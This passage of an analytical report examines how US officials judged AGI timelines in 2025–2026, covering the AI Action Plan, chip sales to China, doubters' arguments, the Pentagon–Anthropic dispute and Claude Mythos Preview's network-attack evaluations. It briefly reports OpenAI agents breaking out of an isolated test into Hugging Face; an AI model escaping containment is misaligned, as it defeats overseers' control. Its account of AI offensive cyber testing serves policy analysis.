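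Their published forecasts have moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026 they expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian summary of a report in *The Guardian*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly since their previous update.

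### What Vance took from it

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo, who by then said 2028 was more likely than 2027. Douthat next interviewed Vance, in Rome, for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, released on 21 May. Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", almost certainly meaning "AI 2027".

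He did not accept its timetable. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and thought truck drivers might work safer hours for better pay. He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots. But he also said the country could "very soon" have no cybersecurity, and nobody's bank account would be safe.

Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange in his newsletter *AI #117*, thought the answer was much better than he had expected and saw it as an opening to seek a joint pause with China.

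Mowshowitz was right that Vance had not ruled out a pause. But the dilemma Vance described exists whether superintelligence is two years away or 20, so his answer is poor evidence of when he expected it. His remarks on jobs are better evidence. In August, while defending the administration's AI plan, he was still "very skeptical" that AI would destroy everyone's job, according to NTD's *'I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job'* (2025).

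### Sacks says the forecasts failed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that on the following Saturday Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He described those narratives as a prediction of "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. The full post, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), gave this evidence:

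- The best models had similar benchmark scores and kept overtaking one another, which Sacks said should be impossible during a rapid takeoff.
- Models were developing different strengths, in areas such as coding and mathematics, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.
- Five large American companies were competing, while open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost.
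- People still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the output.

Sacks called this a "Goldilocks" situation, good for competition and bad for anyone hoping to monopolise AI, but acknowledged that "this could change". Cowen agreed and found the replies to the post "rather unconvincing".

Sacks declared the "AI 2027" forecast wrong more than a year before the predicted takeoff. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had put the takeoff in 2027, not 2025, after AI had automated programming. Before that, they predicted that rival companies, and even an open model, would catch up with OpenBrain's public products. Close competition in August 2025 was therefore consistent with their forecast.

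He also confused the question of whether one company will pull away from the others with the question of whether AGI is near. Five companies could all reach AGI soon, within a few months of one another, and their models would have similar scores and keep overtaking each other on the way.

His point about uneven abilities was stronger. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted by tportal, said many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year because they had seen how uneven AI performance was. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) found the same unevenness a year after "AI 2027" appeared. Agents for shopping and web browsing had struggled to win customers, while agents for research and coding had improved enormously.

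Coding is the ability that matters most for a takeoff. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that by June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and had warned that AI might begin improving itself sooner than many people believed. In November *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence could come as early as 2027 because AI was speeding up research.

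These are forecasts and company statements, and no company has yet pulled far ahead of the others. Sacks described the 2025 market accurately, and much of his description still holds. He had less reason to treat it as a refutation, because the process he said had failed had barely had time to start.

Sacks may have had reasons other than belief for arguing that AGI was not near. He kept some technology investments under White House ethics waivers, but AI investors usually gain when people think AGI is near, so money alone does not explain his position. His opposition to regulation explains more, because the case for safety laws is weaker if AGI is distant. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires (Fortune, 2025). He was still attacking Dario Amodei's proposals for regulation in August 2026, some time after leaving the White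 House (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

### The other officials

Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was blunter than Sacks. In a post on X that August, he called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively proved it wrong. Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States rejected global governance of AI, and he listed a fixation on "so-called existential risk" among the obstacles to progress.

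The Pentagon's leaders said less about AGI. In November Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six and included "applied artificial intelligence". In December Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the department's staff a website with commercial chatbots and announced that the future of American warfare "is spelled AI". Neither action is evidence of when they expected AGI.

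| Official | Statement or action | Position on AGI | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | Interview, May 2025: slow economic change, but cybersecurity could vanish "very soon" | Undecided, took the risks seriously | Promises to workers; fear of China |
| Sacks | Post, August 2025: AGI "overhyped" | Denied it was near | Opposition to regulation; investments |
| Krishnan | Post, August 2025: imminent AGI a distraction | Denied it was near | Former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm opposed to most AI rules |
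| Kratsios | UN speech, September 2025: no global governance | Treated it as idle | Opposition to regulation; earlier job at Scale AI |
| Ball | Interview after leaving office, 2025: Republicans are ready to think about keeping human control | Took it seriously, gave no date | Long-standing interest in the subject |
| Hegseth | Launch of Pentagon chatbots, December 2025 | Treated it as idle | Wish to show quick results |
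| Michael | List of six technologies, November 2025 | Treated it as idle | A technology executive's interest in products |

### How the White House worked

Officials' loyalty to Trump makes all of these statements harder to interpret. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview recorded soon after he left government in August, Ball said the presidential personnel office wanted applicants who could predict the president's position on an issue they had never discussed with him, and explain why he would take it. An official chosen for that skill will tend to say in public what he thinks Trump believes. Ball summed up the president's aim for the AI plan as "Achieve American AI dominance", and a forecast of AGI would have added little to that.

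Ball had been a senior adviser in the science office, where he drafted most of the plan. The office had only 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with the roughly 150 he had heard it had under Biden. Its influence grew in late May, when Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, reorganised the National Security Council. After that, "anything vaguely AI-related" came to Ball by default. The reorganisation thus moved AI policy away from the council, where Tarun Chhabra and others had thought hardest under Biden about a military contest over advanced models.

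Few of Ball's colleagues had settled ideas about AI, and they had little time to form any. He said that the chief of staff looked about ten days ahead, and that people had to arrive with their ideas complete because the White House was a poor place to develop new ones. A forecast of AGI three years away was unlikely to get attention there, whether or not anyone believed it.

### The AI Action Plan

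Trump announced the plan on 23 July 2025. Ball had drafted most of it by late April, then spent about two and a half months working with the agencies. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which made leaks and long disputes less likely, and he used AI models to predict each agency's objections. The finished plan has more than 90 recommendations on subjects from power lines to military drones.

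Although the drafters avoided the term AGI, they wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and they included several measures that would matter a great deal if AGI were close:

- The Commerce Department would test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, would lead the work with the companies' cooperation.
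- DARPA would lead research into how models work inside and how people can control them.
- Intelligence agencies would watch foreign frontier AI projects.
- The government would build highly secure data centres for military and intelligence work.
- Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

By July, the Trump administration was recommending much the same testing that Biden's officials had wanted, but under a new name and for security reasons. In February it had mocked "hand-wringing about safety." Ball had argued in November 2024 that Trump's government might be more receptive to worries about AI safety than a Democratic one. He told Statecraft that he felt "great" about that argument because Republicans already cared about values and human control.

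The plan gave no orders and no new money, though an administration that expected to lose control of AI within three years would probably have asked Congress for both. But Ball had limited himself from the start to steps that agencies could take under existing laws and budgets, so the lack of orders and money may reflect that limit more than what he expected from the technology.

### The Genesis Mission

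On 24 November Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The China commission had used the same comparison for its AGI programme, but the Genesis Mission had a different purpose.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the Energy Department would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train AI models, and have the models run robotic laboratories. Research areas included biotechnology, fusion, critical materials and chips. Officials described AI as "a scientific tool". They wanted federal research to become much more productive "within a decade" and America to stay ahead in "the AI race".

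Genesis has a ten-year goal, which a planner who expected AGI in 2027 would have been unlikely to choose, because AGI would overturn the plan in its second year. The models it is meant to produce predict such things as protein shapes and the properties of new materials, so they are close to the 2021 commission's view of AI as many useful tools. However, a very capable AI would need automated laboratories like the mission's to do science without people. The mission could later become part of a government AGI project, but its founders did not present it as one.

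### Selling chips to China

The decisions on chips are the best evidence of what the administration expected, because they meant giving something up. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, which Anthropic had asked the government to control. In July it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. On 8 December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much better chip, for a 25 percent share, but not sales of Nvidia's newest chips.

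By Nvidia's own figures the H200 does up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H20 does 296 trillion, a ratio of about 6.7. Suppose a Chinese company ran 100,000 H200s at a third of full speed. It could match the largest American training run in Luong's comparison, $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, in

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 7.6 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds},$$

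or about three months. The same number of H20s would need more than a year and a half.

Supporters of selling chips to China argued that Chinese companies should depend on American hardware. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to it. Sacks and Krishnan both measured success in the AI race by market share, and a country that refuses to sell to its largest rival gives up some share. Ball told Statecraft that selling was "a very reasonable strategy" if Washington also tightened controls on chipmaking tools. But he wanted a formula under which America would sell a set number of chips that were a set percentage better than China's best. He also noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make only a limited number of chips, so selling some to China leaves fewer for American companies that want them.

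The strategy of keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia looks weaker the sooner AGI is expected. The benefits of dependence take many years to appear, while a chip sold in early 2026 may run for about five. An official who expects AGI in 2045 can assume that the chip will be scrap by then and that the customer may still be buying from Nvidia, but one who expects it in 2029 has to assume that the chip will be helping a Chinese laboratory when AGI arrives. Beijing further weakened the strategy by discouraging its companies from buying the H20, which suggested that it did not intend to let them become dependent.

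The sales therefore fit Sacks's view of AGI much better than Amodei's, but they do not prove that Trump shared Sacks's view or had any view of AGI at all. He was negotiating over tariffs and the rare earths that American factories need, and Lutnick linked the H20 decision to those talks. The government also stood to collect a share of the revenue. Trump could have made both decisions simply to get a trade deal, without asking his advisers when AGI would come. Several of those advisers changed their tone in 2026, when new models proved capable of attacking computer networks.

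## 2024 to 2026: the doubters and their arguments

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan based much of their case against imminent AGI on the state of the market in August 2025. Other doubters in and around the security community had reasons that did not depend on one disappointing product launch. A few thought that today's methods would never produce AGI, or that soldiers could not trust them. Many accepted that AGI might come but thought it was the wrong thing to plan around. Results in 2026 badly weakened the claim that progress had levelled off, but weakened the other arguments much less.

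### Whether today's methods can reach AGI

Unlike a person learning a job, a language model keeps no lasting skill from its work unless its developers train it again. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called learning on the fly an open research problem. If AGI needs this ability and more computing power does not supply it, the orders-of-magnitude growth that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted will only produce better models with the same limitation.

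Most AI researchers seem to have had similar doubts in early 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by their professional association. Of those surveyed, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

But "current approaches" change every year. OpenAI had already trained o3 to search the web and use other tools while it reasoned, which earlier chatbots could not do. The researchers could be right about the methods of early 2025, and AGI could still arrive soon if companies found better ones. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves thought a much improved o3, which would need no scientific breakthrough, might meet some definitions of AGI.

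Models have improved a great deal since then. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test gives a model unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of these games. The figures below come mainly from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its May update, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

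| Measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet released | Not yet released | 0.5% for the best model in March; 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September |

Epoch AI's index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who thought in August 2025 that progress had plateaued was wrong.

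METR's results are harder to interpret. A correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's chart, the best-known one of AI progress, therefore cannot show whether growth in time horizons has since sped up or slowed down.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model memory and tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, raised a similar problem after Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Google disclosed later in the announcement that the prompt was many thousands of lines long,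 and it did not publish the prompt or the code. Kapoor and Narayanan still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its overall research speed. A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. If coding takes up a share $f$ of research time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

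$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If coding takes 40 percent of research time and becomes eight times faster, research becomes only about 1.5 times faster. For research speed to double at that coding speed, coding would have to take 57 percent of the time. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

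Today's methods may still stop short of AGI. But anyone who expects this now has to explain which ability is missing and why the next change of method will not supply it.

### Whether soldiers can trust it

A system that does well in tests can fail in war, where conditions are unfamiliar and the enemy is trying to fool it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They leave military AI aside, but one of their medical examples shows the danger. Epic's program for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the infection.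 A targeting program could rely on an equally useless clue, and its users might not find out until they were in combat.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, said in February 2026 that language models were not ready for national security work, least of all in fully autonomous weapons. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies robotics at George Mason University, says generative AI makes too many mistakes and wants the government to keep it out of weapon controls. Both were judging the technology as it exists, so they could hold these views whether they expected AGI soon or decades from now.

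METR's time horizon can mislead because it uses a 50 percent success rate. Suppose a model with a horizon of $h$ hours is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any moment. Its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is then $2^{-t/h}$. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, and 99.9 percent of the time only on tasks of less than a minute and a half. Real models do not fail this evenly, but the example shows how a model that can sometimes complete tasks that take a person two working days may still be too unreliable to do 15-minute tasks unsupervised.

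Some military work doesn't need such reliability. An analyst can check a translation before acting on it, and a hacker can try an attack many times. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is over 99 percent ($1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$). Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expected cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest and most dangerously, because it already moves at machine speed, while physical warfare has to wait for logistics.

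*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly questions whether an AGI's genius or speed would be decisive on the battlefield. A commander with a brilliant plan still needs fuel and ammunition. AI improved enough in 2026 that unreliability is now a weak objection to using it in cyber operations, but it remains a good objection to letting a model fire weapons.

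### Whether being first matters

In September 2023 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that it was paying too much attention to which country makes breakthroughs (Ding 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). He argued that how widely a country uses them matters more for its long-term economic power. Analysts had overrated the Soviet Union, he said, because it was good at inventing things but bad at spreading them.

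Ding thought many were making the same mistake about China. He divided the measures in a 2020 ranking of countries' innovation into those reflecting invention and those reflecting diffusion. China's average rank for invention was 13.8, close to America's 11.9, but its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, compared with America's 26.9. By one basic standard of quality, China had 29 universities able to train AI engineers, compared with 159 in America.

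Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to AI in general. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange them around production lines and give workers more autonomy and different training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They also think that no country will hold a lasting lead in models, because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build them and most work for private companies, where secrets are hard to keep.

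These arguments support policies other than a race to AGI. Ding wanted Washington to support community colleges and help small businesses adopt AI. He also advised it to focus on "running fast" rather than restricting China's access to technology, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*. Some former defense officials reached similar conclusions. Scharre described an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, and noted that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who had both worked on new technology at the Pentagon, argued in "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025) that America was falling behind in the real competition because it was chasing superintelligence.

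Ding was badly wrong when he told the senators that China was "years, not months" behind in language models. DeepSeek released R1 only 16 months later. His mistake partly supports his main argument, because a lead that disappears so quickly is a poor basis for lasting power. But it also shows that China can catch up faster than he thought. Some of his evidence on diffusion was already old, including cloud computing figures from 2018. By early 2026, when he described a decades-long "diffusion marathon" in the interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Chinese companies were working hard to spread their models.

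People who expect AGI soon reply that a machine capable of almost any cognitive work could do much of the work needed to adopt it. It could rewrite a company's old software, redesign its procedures and train its staff, so adoption may not be as slow as it was for electricity. But it could not make a regulator approve a medical device sooner or persuade a general to trust it.

Ding told the senators that his argument had "less bearing" on military power. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with them about the slow effect on jobs but thought that AI's unexpected dangerous abilities justified extraordinary government action. They replied that society should strengthen its defenses instead, but acknowledged that an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore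 gives officials good reason to expect gradual economic change but very little reassurance about cyberattacks.

The economic part of the argument has held up well. Large companies are adopting AI quickly but have not yet made much money from it. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis used census data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but that the share of companies seeing any effect on operating profit was still 37 percent.

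### Whether anyone can plan for "AGI"

Kapoor and Narayanan describe AGI as "not actionable" and contrast it with the atomic bomb. Everyone at the 1945 test could see that the bomb worked, and it changed the war within weeks. They expect that nobody will be able to tell exactly when a company has built AGI, and that the announcement will have no immediate effect.

People define AGI in several ways, each with problems. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but whether a system does so depends on outside conditions as well as its abilities. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people allow it to run trials on patients. Definitions based on understanding or reasoning require a way to see those qualities inside a model, which nobody has. Definitions based on tests are the easiest to apply, but models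 can pass exams without being able to do the job. One widely used forecasting question defines parity between humans and machines by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so the 95 percent chance that forecasters gave it by 2040 is weak evidence about AGI as most officials understand it.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served in the Navy and has written about how armed forces struggle with information technology, complained in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher expects AGI, much like earlier non-kinetic technologies, to add to existing security problems rather than replace them. Some security practitioners surveyed in mid-2026 also reject AGI as a frame.

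Governments can still plan for AGI even though the term is vague. They prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on what would count as the start of one. They can also watch for particular abilities, such as breaking into a power company's network or doing AI research without human help. Kapoor and Narayanan want early warning systems for AI that improves itself, and point out that such an AI need not be AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja chose the same development as their red line for deterrence, although they worry far more about superintelligence than Kapoor and Narayanan do.

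Events in 2026 made the term AGI look even less useful. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed a test with AGI in its name using one scaffold, but failed more than a third of it using another. The organisation behind the test declined to call the model AGI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about control has held up less well. They distinguish an AI's capability from its *power*, meaning what people let it do, and argue that people can keep even a very capable AI as a tool. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to isolate them. OpenAI had not meant to give them that power but failed to withhold it, and officials need to plan for such failures however they define AGI.

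### Whether the forecasts are a sales pitch

AGI forecasts help AI companies raise money, and the AI Now Institute argues that they also give more power to the few companies that can afford the data centres. If people believe AGI will soon cure diseases and solve climate change, almost any sacrifice now seems acceptable. Warnings of catastrophe can have the same effect, since they make flawed products look irresistible.

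For the purposes of their agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that could earn $100 billion in profits, which fits this account.

The AI Now Institute also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative. The administration was attracted by promises of new military abilities and worried that Japan would dominate AI. The programme did not meet its own goals. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, sees a similar danger now. In the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she says companies use the race with China to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications".

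But someone with a financial interest can still be right, and neither Yoshua Bengio nor Daniel Kokotajlo was selling AI when he warned that AGI might be near. The Strategic Computing Initiative is good evidence that Washington can waste money on AI, but it doesn't reveal much about the limits of models trained with far more computing power.

The institute was also too dismissive of the models. In 2025 it wrote of their "shallowness" and cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test that companies used to suggest AGI was close. The best score on the hardest level was about 5 percent that July. According to QbitAI (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. The test is still narrow because its problems have clear answers, but a model that can solve nearly all of them is not shallow.

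What remains is the case for independent testing, which is especially strong when an agency is buying AI for war.

### What China is trying to build

On 19 August 2025, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, published "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." in *The New York Times*. They wrote, in a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), that nobody knew how soon AGI could be achieved, and that by being "solely fixated" on it America risked falling behind China in using existing technology. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission and helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* five months earlier, so readers could not easily dismiss him as someone who thought AI unimportant. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, took the article as one of several signs that Washington's shared view of AI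 and American power was breaking down.

That April, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on competition with China, "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." Luong had reached much the same conclusion for the China commission shortly before, but Chan argued it in more detail. He stressed the policymakers' interest in robots, where China's manufacturing is an advantage. The Chinese company Unitree said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

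Chan did find a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its purpose is to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips. He said American export controls in 2022 and 2023 helped drive it. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent before 2023.

Chan acknowledged that Alibaba, like DeepSeek, talks about building AGI. Chan also acknowledged that China focuses on applications partly because it is short of chips and capital, a possibility Luong had left open. Beijing might change course if the shortage ended. At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood described a Communist Party "desperate to usurp American leadership" and said Chinese companies were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI.

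One disputed method is *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns, and Chan agreed that Washington should prevent them. The campaigns show that Chinese companies badly want better models. But a company that only meant to sell cheap software to factories would want them too, so distillation doesn't show whether Chinese companies are racing to build AGI or to sell applications.

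Chinese companies' behaviour is stronger evidence of Beijing's goals. Like DeepSeek, many were still publishing model weights and detailed technical reports in April 2026. They were also still competing with one another, whereas a government racing to AGI would probably have pooled their scarce chips in one project. On the public evidence, the doubters are right that Beijing has not made AGI its goal, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say what it would do with ten times as many chips.

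Chan put Chinese models several months or more behind American ones. If that gap persists, China could reach AGI soon after America does, even without aiming for it, because its companies could copy the American one.

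## January to August 2026: models that could attack networks

In 2026 many officials began to treat AI as an urgent security problem, mainly because new models could break into computer networks. The year began with a contract dispute over a model the Pentagon already used.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

At the start of the year, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon used for classified work. American forces used it, through the software company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Emil Michael's account that Anthropic then asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took it as a warning that the software might refuse an instruction during the next fight. He said that when he told Pete Hegseth, it was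 "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon".

On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to let the military use Claude without restrictions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if Amodei refused. That would stop contractors from using Claude in military work. Alternatively, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used for his reporting rule, to make the company supply a version without safeguards. A defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking only because "we need them and we need them now". The next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the act to let officials "extort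 American companies".

Amodei would not give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without a person. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also worried that powerful AI could combine scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life. A model can be too unreliable for weapons but capable enough for surveillance, because an agency watching millions of people can tolerate errors that would kill civilians if a weapon made them.

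Trump then told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth applied the supply-chain label. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the formal letter had arrived on 4 March and that the company would challenge the label in court. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran.

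Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. The threats do conflict, but both reflected the worry that an army dependent on one supplier is vulnerable if that supplier can refuse, especially when the product is good. Michael responded by seeking to buy from several companies on the same terms, and he reached a deal with OpenAI and brought in xAI.

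Both sides therefore thought the technology was very important, but neither side's position depended on believing that AGI was near. Hegseth's final choice suggests that he did not expect one company's lead to be decisive. Banning the supplier of the Pentagon's best model would be extremely risky if a few months' advantage in AI could settle a war, but only inconvenient if several companies would soon sell something about as good. But anger may explain the decision just as well, since some Pentagon officials had come to loathe Amodei during the negotiations.

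### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company said Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair important software before other companies built similar models.

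Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provided the best independent evidence. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

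Mythos made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. Still, if all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, Mythos would have to complete each one about 96 percent of the time to succeed in even 30 percent of attempts, since $0.963^{32} \approx 0.30$. Mythos sometimes overcame the build-up of small errors that Trent Kannegieter had warned about.

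However, the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against strong defenses. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, although The Decoder reported that a later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

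Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating to promote its product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber tests and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure *exploitation*, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

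### The reaction in Washington

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and spoke of "a sense of urgency". Anthropic had briefed officials before the release, and most of the independent testing came later, so officials must at first have relied heavily on what the company told them.

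JD Vance was alarmed too. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) describes an April call in which he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to people familiar with the call. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that Vance and Bessent held a call, probably the same one, about a week before the announcement.

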